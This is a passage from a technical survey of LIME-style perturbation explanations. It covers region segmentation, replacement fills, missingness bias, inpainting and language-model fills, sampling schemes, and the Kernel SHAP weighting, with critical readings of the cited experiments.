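| Text boxes and 4 × 4 grid | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

Telnoff and colleagues attribute the better repeatability to regions that match the document's structure, but the number of regions seems to explain at least as much. The plain grid is not based on structure, yet with only 16 regions it is the most repeatable of all. Combining the text boxes with increasingly fine grids steadily lowers repeatability until it falls below SLIC's. Telnoff and colleagues also found that images with more regions needed more samples before repeated runs agreed. They do not state how many documents and runs the averages cover.

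The text boxes beat every alternative on the insertion and deletion tests, but much of this advantage reflects how the procedure handles the blank paper between them. When the boxes are the only regions, that paper belongs to no region. Making it a single extra region, without changing the boxes, cuts the insertion score from 0.76 to 0.18 and raises the deletion score from 0.03 to 0.36.

Earlier research found that many RVL-CDIP documents carry identification codes typical of their class, and that classifiers lose accuracy when researchers cover these codes. In a sample of 60 documents, the explanations with text boxes gave the code the highest score in 15. For those 15, SLIC placed the code among the top five regions in only 5. In the other 10, its average rank was about 39 and its lowest was 71, so someone who looked only at the top few regions, as is usual, would have missed the shortcut.

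Telnoff and colleagues attribute this to the size of the SLIC superpixels, which merge a small code with the surrounding background. The shape-detector result suggests another cause, since a code that straddles several superpixels gets a much smaller score in each. The count favours text boxes because it starts from documents where the boxes ranked the code first, so it does not show how often SLIC finds a code that the boxes miss. Telnoff and colleagues also report no test that covered the codes in these 15 documents.

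### Regions drawn by hand

A person who knows what an image shows can draw better borders than an algorithm that uses only colours. *LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021), a version of LIME, therefore lets the user outline an area or upload an existing outline, such as a radiologist's marking of a lesion. The software then uses k-means clustering to divide the inside and the outside into superpixels separately, so no superpixel crosses the outline. The user chooses how many superpixels to make on each side, and the software suggests numbers that would keep their sizes equal.

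This helps when the important object has no sharp edge or when something partly hides it. In one photograph of a skin lesion, standard LIME divided the lesion into two superpixels and the surrounding skin into many small ones, so the most interesting area got the least detail. *LIMEcraft* lets the user divide the lesion more finely and the surrounding skin more coarsely.

A fixed outline can also make explanations more robust. Hryniewska and colleagues added random noise to ten MNIST digits and measured how much the explanations changed. They used k-means superpixels for both methods, so the main difference was the hand-drawn outline of the digit. The two methods did about equally well with little noise, but *LIMEcraft*'s explanations changed less with strong noise because the noise could not shift the outline. Because the test altered the input, it measured robustness, although the paper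 describes the result as better repeatability. The sample was also very small, and digits are easy images.

In a study with 20 participants, *LIMEcraft* got higher ratings than LIME on every question, with some of the largest differences on the placement of borders. Participants disagreed about whether they would use *LIMEcraft* in the future. The ratings show that people like to choose their own regions, but they don't show that the resulting scores are more correct.

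Hryniewska and colleagues acknowledge a more serious problem, which is that people outline what they expect to be important. A doctor who overlooks a lesion will not mark it. In *LIMEcraft* the unmarked part of the image still gets scores, though possibly coarse ones. *XAI-CLIP* goes further, with a setting that perturbs only the pixels inside predefined regions of interest, to avoid spurious effects from the background. Perturbing only the animals in the husky classifier's images could never have revealed the influence of the snow.

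### Regions from segmentation models

Drawing outlines by hand is too slow for large numbers of images. Neural networks trained to segment photographs can draw them automatically, and the resulting regions tend to follow whole objects instead of patches of colour. *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) introduced DSEG-LIME, which takes its regions from such a network, usually Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM).

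SAM can return overlapping segments, such as a car, its door and its windscreen. DSEG-LIME discards segments smaller than 500 pixels and arranges the rest in a tree, where a segment that lies mostly within a larger one becomes a branch of the larger one. Leftover pixels join the nearest segment. LIME then scores the top-level segments, which do not overlap. If the user wants more detail, DSEG-LIME splits the highest-scoring segments into their parts and runs LIME again.

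The main test used 100 images, the image network EfficientNetB4 and 256 samples per explanation. Knab and colleagues adjusted the conventional algorithms to produce about as many regions as SAM, roughly 21 per image. Each explanation highlighted up to three regions. Removing these regions changed the predicted class in 72 images with DSEG-LIME, compared with 39 for SLIC, 33 for quickshift, 43 for Felzenszwalb and 44 for watershed. Keeping only these regions preserved the prediction in 77 images with DSEG-LIME, close to the 74 for SLIC and 79 for watershed.

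DSEG-LIME therefore captured more of what the prediction depended on, but part of the gain probably came from its larger regions. Its explanations scored 0.17 on a measure of highlighted area, compared with 0.12 to 0.15 for the other methods. Removing more of an image is more likely to change the prediction. Repeatability hardly differed between methods. Over 16 runs, the average standard deviation of a coefficient was 0.010 with DSEG-LIME and 0.011 or 0.012 with the others. This fits the document results, where repeatability depended heavily on the number of regions. On another network, ResNet-101, DSEG-LIME was slightly less repeatable than the other methods.

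Splitting objects into parts can reveal details that large regions hide. Knab and colleagues explained a picture of a cross between a horse and a zebra, which EfficientNetB4 labelled a zebra. At the top level, DSEG-LIME highlighted the whole animal. After the split, it highlighted the parts with zebra-like patterns, which is far more useful. Across all the images, however, removing the highlighted regions changed 45 predictions with splitting, compared with 72 without it. An object split into several pieces is harder to cover with three highlighted regions, and a classifier that relies on the pieces together gives each one a lower score.

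SAM can also fail completely. It returned a photograph of a hermit crab on sand as a single segment, which left nothing to compare, while SLIC still produced usable regions. SAM 2 gave better regions in several cases where SAM had struggled. *Superpixel Anything* (Walther, Giraud and Clément, 2025) combines the two approaches by making regular superpixels that stay within the object outlines from a pretrained segmentation model. This could avoid both SLIC regions that cross object boundaries and SAM segments that are too large, but the experiments measured segmentation quality and did not test explanations.

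### Whose units are they?

People prefer regions that follow objects. In a study by Knab and colleagues, 87 participants gave DSEG-LIME an average rating of 4.16 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for the next best method, Felzenszwalb. But participants were judging which picture best explained a concept such as "airplane", and a clean cut-out of an airplane does that well even if the network relied mostly on the runway. Knab and colleagues accept that an intuitive explanation may not reflect how the model works, so they also ran tests on the networks.

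A classifier may respond to a patch of fur, to the edge between an animal and the ground, or to a texture that occurs in several objects. Dividing the image by object would put the fur in a larger region, split the edge between two regions and spread the texture across several. Superpixels based on colour are no more likely to match the units the classifier uses, and in one case from the document study they were worse. But object regions look sensible, so a reader sees less reason to doubt them.

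One response is to let the classifier help choose the regions. *Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination* (2021) argues that a segmentation should suit the question, which should take the form "why this class and not that one?" Its method, CLEAR Image, uses an image generator to turn the picture into a similar one from the other class, then uses the differences between the two to guide the segmentation. If the question is why a scan is classified as diseased and not healthy, the regions are based on the changes needed to make it look healthy. The generator therefore influences the explanation, since it may change things that the classifier ignores.

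### What no region can show

Better superpixel borders cannot help when a classifier uses a property of the whole image. For example, the 2016 LIME paper's "retro" model responds to a sepia tint. Suppose its output is the share of the image that is sepia, and LIME replaces removed superpixels with neutral grey. Each superpixel then gets a coefficient equal to its share of the image, which is 1/60 if there are 60 superpixels of equal size. With unequal sizes, LIME would highlight the five largest, perhaps a wall and some sky, wrongly suggesting that their contents matter. If LIME instead fills each removed superpixel with its own average colour, the sepia tint remains and every coefficient is zero.

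Similarly, a high score for a region containing a yellow bus shows where the evidence is, but not whether the classifier relied on the bus's colour, outline or windows. Masks also never move a region, so they cannot show whether the classifier's output depends on the eyes being above the mouth.

Testing such properties requires a different kind of change to the image. *LIMEcraft* includes tools to recolour, reshape, rotate or move a selected area, and Hryniewska and colleagues tried them on a skin-lesion classifier. The network gave the original image a 55% probability of being a common mole. After they changed the lesion's colour, it gave a 99.8% probability of benign keratosis, a different kind of growth. The prediction therefore depended strongly on colour, which no score for the region could have shown. For the "retro" model, an equivalent test would convert the whole photograph to neutral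 colours and compare the two outputs. This takes only two queries, but the user has to suspect the tint first.

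## What takes the place of a removed word or region

A mask marks which words or regions are missing, but most classifiers cannot accept a gap. Convolutional networks, a family of image classifiers that includes ResNet and Inception, slide small filters across a complete grid of pixels, so LIME has to fill the removed regions with some colour. A text classifier will accept a shorter text, but that is a different text, not the original with a gap. The user therefore has to choose what "removed" means, and the scores depend on that choice.

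For text, LIME can delete a word, replace it with a mask token or another placeholder, or replace it with a different word generated by a language model. Suppose a classifier computes a positivity score by adding up the contributions of each word: −0.4 for "terrible", −0.3 for "poor", 0.4 for "great" and 0 for "long" and neutral words. The coefficient of "terrible" is then its contribution minus that of its replacement. It is −0.4 if the word is deleted or replaced with "long", −0.1 if it is replaced with "poor", and −0.8 if it is replaced with "great".

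| Replacement for "terrible" | Text the classifier receives | Coefficient of "terrible" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "The film was" | −0.4 |
| "long" | "The film was long" | −0.4 |
| "poor" | "The film was poor" | −0.1 |
| "great" | "The film was great" | −0.8 |

All four coefficients are correct, but they measure different things. Using a mask token does not avoid the problem, because the token itself contributes to the output, as the attention formula showed.

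For images, the simplest option is a flat colour such as black or grey. By default, the LIME software fills each removed superpixel with its mean colour, but users can choose any colour instead. Other methods blur the region or fill it with random noise, and SLICE adapts the strength of the blur. Inpainting uses a generative network to fill the region with plausible content based on the surrounding pixels.

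### The effect on a linear image model

The influence of the replacement is easiest to calculate for a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = Σᵤ λᵤxᵤ

Here xᵤ is the value of pixel u and λᵤ is its weight. Write ξᵤ for the pixel's value in the original image and rᵤ for its value in the replacement. If pixel u belongs to superpixel j, a sample contains ξᵤ when zⱼ = 1 and rᵤ when zⱼ = 0, which is the same as rᵤ + zⱼ(ξᵤ − rᵤ). Substituting this into the classifier gives

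f(x) = Σᵤ λᵤrᵤ + Σⱼ zⱼ Σ_{u in j} λᵤ(ξᵤ − rᵤ)

The first term is the classifier's output on an image made entirely of replacement, and it does not depend on the mask. The rest is a weighted sum of the mask's entries, so the surrogate can fit it exactly, with coefficients

βⱼ = Σ_{u in j} λᵤ(ξᵤ − rᵤ)

A region's coefficient is therefore the sum, over its pixels, of each pixel's weight times the difference between its original and replacement values. Garreau and Mardaoui proved this for the limit explanation and noted that the kernel width does not affect the coefficient.

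Suppose two flat regions have 100 pixels each, one with brightness 0.9 and the other 0.1, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Every pixel has a weight of 0.01.

| Replacement | Coefficient of the bright region | Coefficient of the dark region |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Mid-grey | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| White | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| Region's own mean colour | 0 | 0 |

Filling removed regions with black makes the bright region look nine times as important as the dark one, and filling them with white does the reverse. Filling each region with its own mean colour gives both a score of zero, because each is a single colour and the fill leaves it unchanged. A reader would take these scores to mean that the classifier ignored both regions, when they show only that LIME never altered them.

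If a region has texture, replacing it with its mean colour recovers only part of the score that black replacement gives. Suppose 50 pixels in a region have brightness 1.0 and weight 0.02, and the other 50 have brightness 0.8 and weight 0. The mean brightness is 0.9, so mean-colour replacement gives a score of 50 × 0.02 × (1.0 − 0.9) = 0.1, whereas black gives 1.0. For a linear model, LIME's default of mean-colour replacement therefore measures the effect of the pattern inside a superpixel but not of its overall colour. Superpixels are usually fairly even in colour, so they tend to be the regions that this replacement changes least.

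A version of the formula also applies to smooth nonlinear networks. Garreau and Mardaoui replaced the fixed weights with the network's gradients, averaged along a straight path from the original image to the replacement image. Each superpixel's score is then the sum of its values under integrated gradients, an explanation method that needs access to the network. On small colour images and a network with one hidden layer, the five highest-scoring superpixels almost always matched LIME's, with a Jaccard coefficient of 0.99. For Inception V3 on photographs, the coefficient was 0.35, compared with about 0.05 for a random choice. For large networks, the formula is therefore only a rough guide to how LIME's scores depend on the replacement.

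Choosing the fill colour more carefully does not always help either. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tried eight rules on a photograph that Inception V3 classified as a band-aid. They filled removed superpixels with black, the superpixel's own mean, the mean of the whole image, the mean of the neighbouring superpixels, or one of several medians taken from the neighbours, the image border or all superpixels. LIME did not rank the band-aid first under any of the eight. They note that LIME struggles when the fill resembles the original or when a region's outline reveals what was there. A band-aid-shaped patch of another colour may still look like a band-aid.

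### Samples unlike the training data

Even a replacement that clearly changes the input can make it unnatural. Deleting words leaves fragments such as "movie bad", and filling regions with a flat color leaves blank patches in a photograph. Such inputs are rare or absent in training sets of whole sentences and ordinary photographs, so the classifier's outputs on them may reflect the damage as much as the remaining words or regions. The surrogate is fitted to those outputs anyway, so the explanation may describe how the classifier responds to damaged inputs instead of why it made the original prediction.

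Removing a word or region can produce an input unlike the training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution. Hryniewska and colleagues cite experiments by Rahnama and Boström (2019) in which LIME's samples differed clearly from the training data. For text, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that altered inputs should stay within the training distribution. They appeal to "social alignment", roughly the idea that an explanation should mean what its readers take it to mean. A reader who sees a high score for "bad" assumes that the word's meaning affected the prediction, not that the classifier reacted to the strange fragment left without it.

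The strength of the objection depends on the classifier. A logistic regression on word counts ignores grammar, so it handles "movie bad" like any other short text. A transformer uses word order and context, so a fragment may change its output for reasons that have little to do with the missing word. Its training also covers mask tokens only partly. BERT, an early and widely used transformer, is first trained on texts with masked words, but usually not when it is later trained as a classifier.

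Unnatural samples also make it possible for a model to behave one way in ordinary use and another way while someone is explaining it.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured how strongly image classifiers react to the damage from removing regions, and called the resulting distortion "missingness bias". They divided each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs into 196 square patches, removed some of the patches, and compared the responses of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size.

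The two networks allow different kinds of removal. A vision transformer turns each patch into a token that also carries the patch's position, and its attention layers accept any number of tokens, so Jain and colleagues could drop the tokens of removed patches without replacing them. For the ResNet, they painted the removed patches black.

With half of the patches black, the ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which are reasonable labels for a grid of black squares. Its predictions changed quickly even when Jain and colleagues removed the least prominent patches first. With a quarter of the image gone, the new labels were largely unrelated to the old ones. The transformer kept its original prediction much longer, and when its label changed, the new one was usually related to the original.

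Other fills did not eliminate the ResNet's bias. A random colour, a random colour for each pixel and the dataset's average colour all gave much the same results as black. Blurring reduced the bias, but Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognise the subject of a fully blurred photograph, so blurring had not removed all the evidence. They reached the same conclusion with superpixels instead of square patches, and with other convolutional networks, including Inception V3.

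This comparison changed both the network and the type of removal. A further test separated their effects by painting patches black for the transformer as well. The bias was still much smaller than in the ResNet, though larger than with dropped tokens, so most of the advantage came from the network itself. This matters to someone who can only query a classifier, because they cannot drop its tokens.

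Jain and colleagues then ran LIME with 1,000 samples per image and eight replacement colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to zero or full strength. For every pair of colours, they compared the highest-scoring patches. The ResNet's explanations agreed across colours barely more than random explanations did. The transformer's explanations agreed perfectly with dropped tokens, but only because dropping tokens uses no replacement colour.

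One test of LIME painted the highest-scoring patches of each image black and counted how often the prediction changed. For the transformer, removing patches from its own LIME explanation changed more predictions than removing patches from the explanation of a second transformer with the same design, the ResNet's explanation or a random one. For the ResNet, all four kinds of explanation, including the random one, performed about equally. This is weaker evidence against LIME than it seems, because if almost any black patches change the prediction, the test cannot distinguish a good explanation from a random one.

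Retraining the ResNet on images with half of their patches missing made the explanations distinguishable, and the ResNet's own explanations then did best. But retraining produces a different network, so its explanations may not hold for the original. A user who can only query the model also cannot retrain it.

Jain and colleagues concluded that dropping tokens substantially reduces the bias and described the shift in predicted classes as eliminated. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) states more generally that a vision transformer can discard tokens "entirely without causing missingness bias". However, a vision transformer can still show the bias when patches are blacked out instead of dropped. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, trained a larger vision transformer, ViT-B16, to find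 tumours in brain scans. When they blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour visible, its prediction could change from "tumor" to "healthy". Across many scans, masking shifted its predictions systematically towards "healthy".

Sridhar and colleagues measured the bias by comparing how often the classifier predicted each class before and after masking. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the frequencies are the same. If a classifier labels half the scans "tumor" before masking and a tenth after it, the divergence is about 0.37. The divergence can be zero even when individual predictions change, because equal numbers of scans can switch between the classes.

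Their remedy, MCal, leaves the classifier unchanged and corrects its outputs. It multiplies the vector of raw class scores by a matrix and adds a constant vector, both chosen so that the corrected prediction on a masked input matches the original prediction on the complete one. The bias grows with the share of the input removed, so Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each share. In tests on medical images, medical questions and tables of patient data, MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining or changing the network's design. Replacing features with average values, or deleting them from text, gave inconsistent results.

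This shows that a simple correction can remove much of the shift in class frequencies. The evidence that it improves explanations is weaker. LIME and SHAP explanations of the corrected brain-scan classifier did better on a test of whether the highest-scoring regions alone preserve the prediction. But MCal is trained to preserve the prediction on masked scans, even when the mask covers the tumour, so the corrected classifier has an advantage on this test regardless of the explanation. The explanation also describes an altered classifier, as it does with retraining.

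### Filling the gap with an image generator

Another approach is to make the altered images look real. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) adds an inpainting network, DeepFill, to three explanation methods. Its version of LIME, LIME-G, draws masks and fits the surrogate as usual, but the inpainter fills all the removed superpixels before the image goes to the classifier.

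The 2019 version of the paper reports a test of whether inpainting really removes an object. Birds were cut out of 1,000 photographs, and the holes were filled with black, noise, blur or inpainted content. Judged by Inception V3's accuracy on the altered images, inpainting removed more of the evidence for the bird than blurring or greying out did. Blur did especially badly. Across 2,000 completely blurred images, the average confidence score was still 0.32, where an even spread over ImageNet's 1,000 classes would give 0.001.

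Agarwal and Nguyen report that inpainting made all three explanation methods more accurate on their tests and less sensitive overall. In their supplementary material, however, LIME-G was more stable than LIME mostly on scenes, close-ups and tiny objects, while LIME was more stable on birds and medium-sized objects. Lindl and colleagues note that in the original tests LIME-G only matched LIME on the saliency metric, which Lindl and colleagues later used themselves.

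In July 2026, Lindl and colleagues updated LIME-G with a newer inpainting network, LaMa, and called the method LILI. They chose LaMa because LIME needs about 1,000 altered images for every explanation, and LaMa is small for an image generator, with 27 million parameters. Diffusion models, which build an image from noise in many steps, can produce better pictures but take much longer.

LILI also enlarges each removed region by a few pixels to keep LaMa from reconstructing what was removed. In one photograph of three rose hips, the superpixels that LIME removed did not quite cover them. LaMa painted the rose hips back in from the slivers left at the edges, and the classifier's confidence stayed high. When the removed area was 8 pixels wider on every side, LaMa painted background instead and the confidence fell sharply. In the linear formula, a faithful reconstruction makes ξᵤ − rᵤ close to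 zero, so the region scores close to zero however much the classifier depends on it.

Lindl and colleagues compared LILI with LIME-G and with LIME's default mean-colour fill, using Inception V3 on ImageNet photographs. They measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when real and altered images produce more similar internal responses in the network. For the saliency metric, they cropped the image to the smallest rectangle around the high-scoring regions, enlarged the crop and classified it. The score is the logarithm of the crop's share of the image minus the logarithm of the class probability, so a small crop with a high class probability gets a low score, which is better. To measure repeatability, they explained each of 100 images ten times with the same superpixels and calculated Kendall's W, which is 1 when all runs rank the superpixels identically.

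| Method | Distance from real images | Saliency metric, mean | Repeatability (Kendall's W) | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, mean colour | 30.5 | −1.63 | 0.889 | 4.4 |
| LIME-G | 56.5 | −1.64 to −1.74 | 0.723 | 8.7 to 9.2 |
| LILI | 6.7 | −1.69 to −1.82 | 0.852 | 12.1 to 12.6 |

The ranges cover enlargements of 0, 3, 5 and 8 pixels, and the repeatability figures for the two inpainting methods use 5 pixels. LILI's images were by far the most realistic. LIME-G's were further from real photographs than LIME's flat patches, so using a generator does not ensure realistic samples. Lindl and colleagues measured the distance between the altered images and the original photographs, so an inpainter that perfectly restored every removed object would get the best possible score, zero, without removing anything.

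LILI scored best on average on the saliency metric with an enlargement of 3 pixels. Its advantage of 0.19 over LIME equals a crop about 17% smaller at the same class probability. The gain is modest, because scores varied far more from image to image and the best enlargement was picked on the same 100 images. The metric also favours compact explanations around one object, which would be wrong for a classifier that relies on the background.

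Both inpainting methods were less repeatable than plain LIME. Lindl and colleagues suggest that this is because LIME always fills a given superpixel with the same colour, whereas an inpainter's fill depends on which other superpixels are missing. A removed patch of leaves may become grass in one sample and a wall in another. The surrogate has only one coefficient for the patch, so these differences act as noise in the fit. Enlarged regions add to the problem because removing one superpixel also removes the edges of its neighbours. LaMa always produces the same fill for the same image and mask, but a generator that draws its output at random would add another source of variation.

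Inpainting can also hide the shortcuts that an explanation ought to reveal. In the husky-and-wolf experiment, the classifier relied on snow. If LIME removes some patches of snow and leaves others, a good inpainter will fill the gaps with snow, the most plausible content. The classifier's output will then barely change, and the snow will get a low score. Filling the gaps with grey is less realistic, but it does remove the snow.

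### Filling the gap with a language model

A language model can generate replacement text, much as an inpainter generates replacement image regions. LLiMe, by Angiulli and colleagues (2025), has a language model paraphrase the text. A free paraphrase may change vocabulary, grammar and tone together, so the surrogate cannot separate their effects on the classifier. LIME-LLM, which Mihaila and colleagues introduced in January 2026, restricts the language model more. LIME-LLM draws a mask, keeps the words marked 1 unchanged, and has the model fill the remaining positions. It produces one text per mask.

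LIME-LLM creates only 20 texts per explanation, all from a single prompt. In half of them, the language model has to choose words that fit the classifier's original label. In the other half, the masks preferentially cover words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, and the model has to push the text towards a different label. The prompt forbids synonyms for important words in this half, so that "terrible" becomes "great" and not "poor".

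Mihaila and colleagues tested the method on BERT classifiers with 150 short texts, 50 each from datasets for sentiment (SST-2), hate speech (HateXplain) and grammatical acceptability (CoLA). They used only texts that BERT had classified correctly, and compared the method's scores with the words that human annotators had marked as important. Their main measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen marked word scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, which would be 0.5 if the scores were random.

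| Method | Sentiment | Hate speech | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM comes first in every column. Mihaila and colleagues attribute LIME's poor results to broken text, which they say provides no signal on the grammar task. But an explanation with no signal would score about 0.5. LIME scored 0.255, which means it usually ranked the marked words below the others. Reversing its ranking would give 0.745, the best result in the table. SHAP also removes tokens, but it scored 0.544.

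The software's default settings are another possible cause. Unless the user specifies a class, LIME explains class 1, which in CoLA means "acceptable", but the test used only unacceptable sentences. Explaining the opposite class reverses the signs of the scores. It would also push the sentiment result towards 0.5, because that test had equal numbers of positive and negative texts. If the LIME baseline ran with this default, the reported gains of 34% to 135% over LIME are weak evidence that fluent text helps. SHAP is the safer comparison, and LIME-LLM's lead over it ranges from 0.05 on grammar to 0.15 on sentiment.

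Agreement with human annotators is also a questionable test for this method. The language model has learned which words people associate with sentiment or hate speech, and LIME-LLM uses these associations when it selects and replaces words. An explanation could therefore match human judgement even if BERT relied on something else. To check for this, one would need a classifier with a known shortcut, like the header words in the newsgroup experiment.

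The choice of language model also affects the scores. The main results use Claude Sonnet 4.5. With the same classifier and texts, switching to GPT-4.1 lowered the sentiment result from 0.681 to 0.578, and switching to Gemini 3 Flash raised the hate-speech result from about 0.63 to 0.659. LLiMe failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of the hate-speech texts, probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases. Mihaila and colleagues report the variation over 30 random seeds for LIME but only single values for LIME-LLM, so its repeatability is unknown.

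## How many features each sample removes

LIME can test a feature by removing it almost alone or along with half of the input, and the results can differ greatly. The perturbation distribution determines which kind of test is more common. The LIME software uses one distribution for text and another for images.

For a text with d distinct words, it picks a number of deletions from 1 to d, all equally likely, and then picks that many words at random. For an image, it flips a fair coin for each superpixel. Each feature is missing from about half of the samples under both schemes. The difference lies in how many features go missing together, as the figures for d = 50 show:

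| Features removed out of 50 | Text scheme | Image scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 2% of samples | 1 in 22 trillion |
| 10 or fewer | 20% | 1 in 84,000 |
| 18 to 32 | 30% | 97% |
| 40 or more | 22% | 1 in 84,000 |

A default text run of 5,000 samples therefore contains about 1,000 texts that have lost ten words or fewer, including about 100 that have lost only one. A default image run of 1,000 samples has about a 1% chance of containing a random image that has lost ten regions or fewer. The random image with the fewest missing regions typically lacks 14. The software also always includes the original image in the run.

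Finer segmentation makes this worse, because the share of superpixels removed, like the share of heads in a series of coin flips, settles near one half as their number grows. With 200 superpixels, more than 99% of the samples lose between 40% and 60% of them.

visualime, a reimplementation of LIME for images, makes the coin's probability a setting, with 0.5 as the default. If each of 50 regions disappeared with probability 0.1, 99% of the samples would lose ten or fewer. But each region would then be missing from only about 100 of 1,000 samples, which gives a less precise estimate of the average output without it.

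### What the coefficients average over

Suppose that all samples count equally, which ignores LIME's distance weights. Coin flips make the entries of the mask independent, and with independent inputs the least-squares coefficient of region j is the covariance of the classifier's output with zⱼ, divided by the variance of zⱼ. The variance of a fair coin is 1/4. The covariance is half the gap between the average output when region j is present and the average over all samples. Dividing gives the formula that Garreau and Mardaoui derived, twice that gap. The overall average lies halfway between the averages with and without the region, so the formula simplifies to

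βⱼ = average output with region j present − average output with region j absent

Every mask that keeps region j has a counterpart that differs only in j. The coefficient is therefore the average effect of restoring region j over all 2^(d−1) arrangements of the other regions. In nearly all of these arrangements about half of the image is missing, so the coefficient can be a poor guide to what the region contributes to the intact photograph.

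A classifier might output 1 if at least 80% of the regions covering an animal are present, and 0 otherwise. Restoring one of these regions changes the output only if the image was exactly one region short of that threshold. The table shows the effect of dividing the same animal into more regions. The last column is approximate and assumes many features in total.

| Regions covering the animal | Regions needed | Coefficient of each, coin flips | Samples with enough regions, coin flips | Samples with enough regions, text scheme |
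|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0.25 | 19% | 33% |
| 10 | 8 | 0.070 | 5.5% | 27% |
| 20 | 16 | 0.0074 | 0.6% | 24% |
| 40 | 32 | 0.0001 | 0.009% | 22% |

With 40 regions, fewer than one run in ten would include a random sample that the classifier still recognises. In the other runs, the classifier would output 0 for every random sample, which leaves almost no information for the fit. The classifier and the photograph are the same in every row.

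The text scheme avoids this because it behaves almost as if it first picked a keep rate q between 0 and 1 and then kept each word with probability q. Words therefore tend to be kept or removed together, and any two are both present in about a third of the samples, compared with a quarter under coin flips. This is why the text formula from Mardaoui and Garreau compares a word with other words instead of with the overall average. Its error shrinks in proportion to 1/d.

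The two formulas are easier to compare in terms of the keep rate. Let Δⱼ(q) be the average effect of restoring feature j when every other feature survives with probability q. Without distance weights, the limit coefficients are

- images: βⱼ = Δⱼ(½)
- text: βⱼ ≈ ∫₀¹ 6q(1 − q) Δⱼ(q) dq

In the weight 6q(1 − q), the factor q(1 − q) is the variance of a mask entry at keep rate q, and the 6 makes the weights integrate to one. Text LIME therefore also gives the most weight to half-deleted inputs, but it includes the effects at all other keep rates. The weight is 1.5 at q = 0.5 and 0.54 at q = 0.9.

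Staying close to the original has the drawback of understating duplicate evidence, which heavy removal reveals. Suppose a photograph shows two cats, each in one superpixel, and the classifier needs only one of them to detect a cat. Restoring a cat matters only when the other is missing, so Δ(q) = 1 − q. Each cat gets 0.5 under coin flips but only 0.1 at a keep rate of 0.9, and removing either cat alone from the full image changes nothing. The same problem hurt the greedy method, which removed words one at a time, in the 2016 LIME experiments.

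### Kernel SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced Kernel SHAP, which fits the same kind of linear surrogate as LIME but weights the masks differently and uses no penalty on the coefficients. A mask that keeps s of the d features has the weight

π(s) = (d − 1) / (C(d, s) · s · (d − s))

where C(d, s) is the number of different masks that keep exactly s features. For d = 50, a mask that keeps 49 features has a weight of 0.02, as does a mask that keeps only one. A mask that keeps 25 has a weight of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. There are vastly more masks of the second kind, but even all of them together have only about a thirteenth of the combined weight of the 50 masks that remove a single feature.

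Nearly full and nearly empty masks therefore dominate the fit. Masks that remove 10 features or fewer carry 35% of the total weight, and masks that remove 40 or more carry another 35%. Masks that remove 18 to 32 features, which make up almost the whole sample in image LIME, carry 14%.

The formula divides by zero for the full mask and the empty mask, so their weights are infinite. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, explains that Kernel SHAP treats these two masks as constraints. The intercept must equal the output with everything removed, and the intercept plus all the coefficients must equal the output for the original input. In the earlier two-word example, the intercept becomes 0.35 instead of 0.3375. The scores for "great" and "fun" stay at 0.475 and 0.075, so the intercept and scores now add up to exactly 0.90, the classifier's output for the full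 review.

With these weights, the coefficients are Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a team's winnings among its members. Calculating them involves removing every feature, then restoring the features one at a time, in every possible order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in output when it is restored. Each feature returns equally often at every position in the order, so its effect in a nearly empty input counts as much as its effect in a half-full or nearly full one.

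The regression arrives at the same values because its weights also balance the mask sizes. Only masks that keep exactly one of two features, i and j, affect the difference between their coefficients. Among masks that keep s features, C(d − 2, s − 1) keep i without j, and as many keep j without i. Multiplying that number by π(s) gives 1/d for every s. Every mask size therefore has the same influence on the difference, just as every position in the order does for Shapley values, so the difference between the coefficients equals the difference between the Shapley values. The constraints fix the sum of the coefficients, and the sum and the differences together determine each coefficient. Lundberg and Lee give a shorter intuition for their proof, that a Shapley value is a difference of averages and least squares produces averages.

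In terms of the keep rate, the Shapley value is the plain average of Δⱼ(q) over all q from 0 to 1. For a classifier that outputs 1 only if p particular features are all present, the three methods give each of those features the following score, again without LIME's distance weights:

| Features required together | Image LIME | Text LIME | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
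| 3 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Only the Kernel SHAP scores add up to 1 in every row. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They also require consistency, which means that a feature's score must not fall if the classifier changes so that the feature's effect rises or stays the same in every combination with the others. They prove that Shapley values are the only scores from a linear surrogate that satisfy both conditions and also give zero to features absent from the original input. They conclude that LIME's settings violate local accuracy, consistency or both. Unweighted coin flips violate only local accuracy. They satisfy consistency because each coefficient is an average of the feature's effects, which cannot fall if none of those effects falls.

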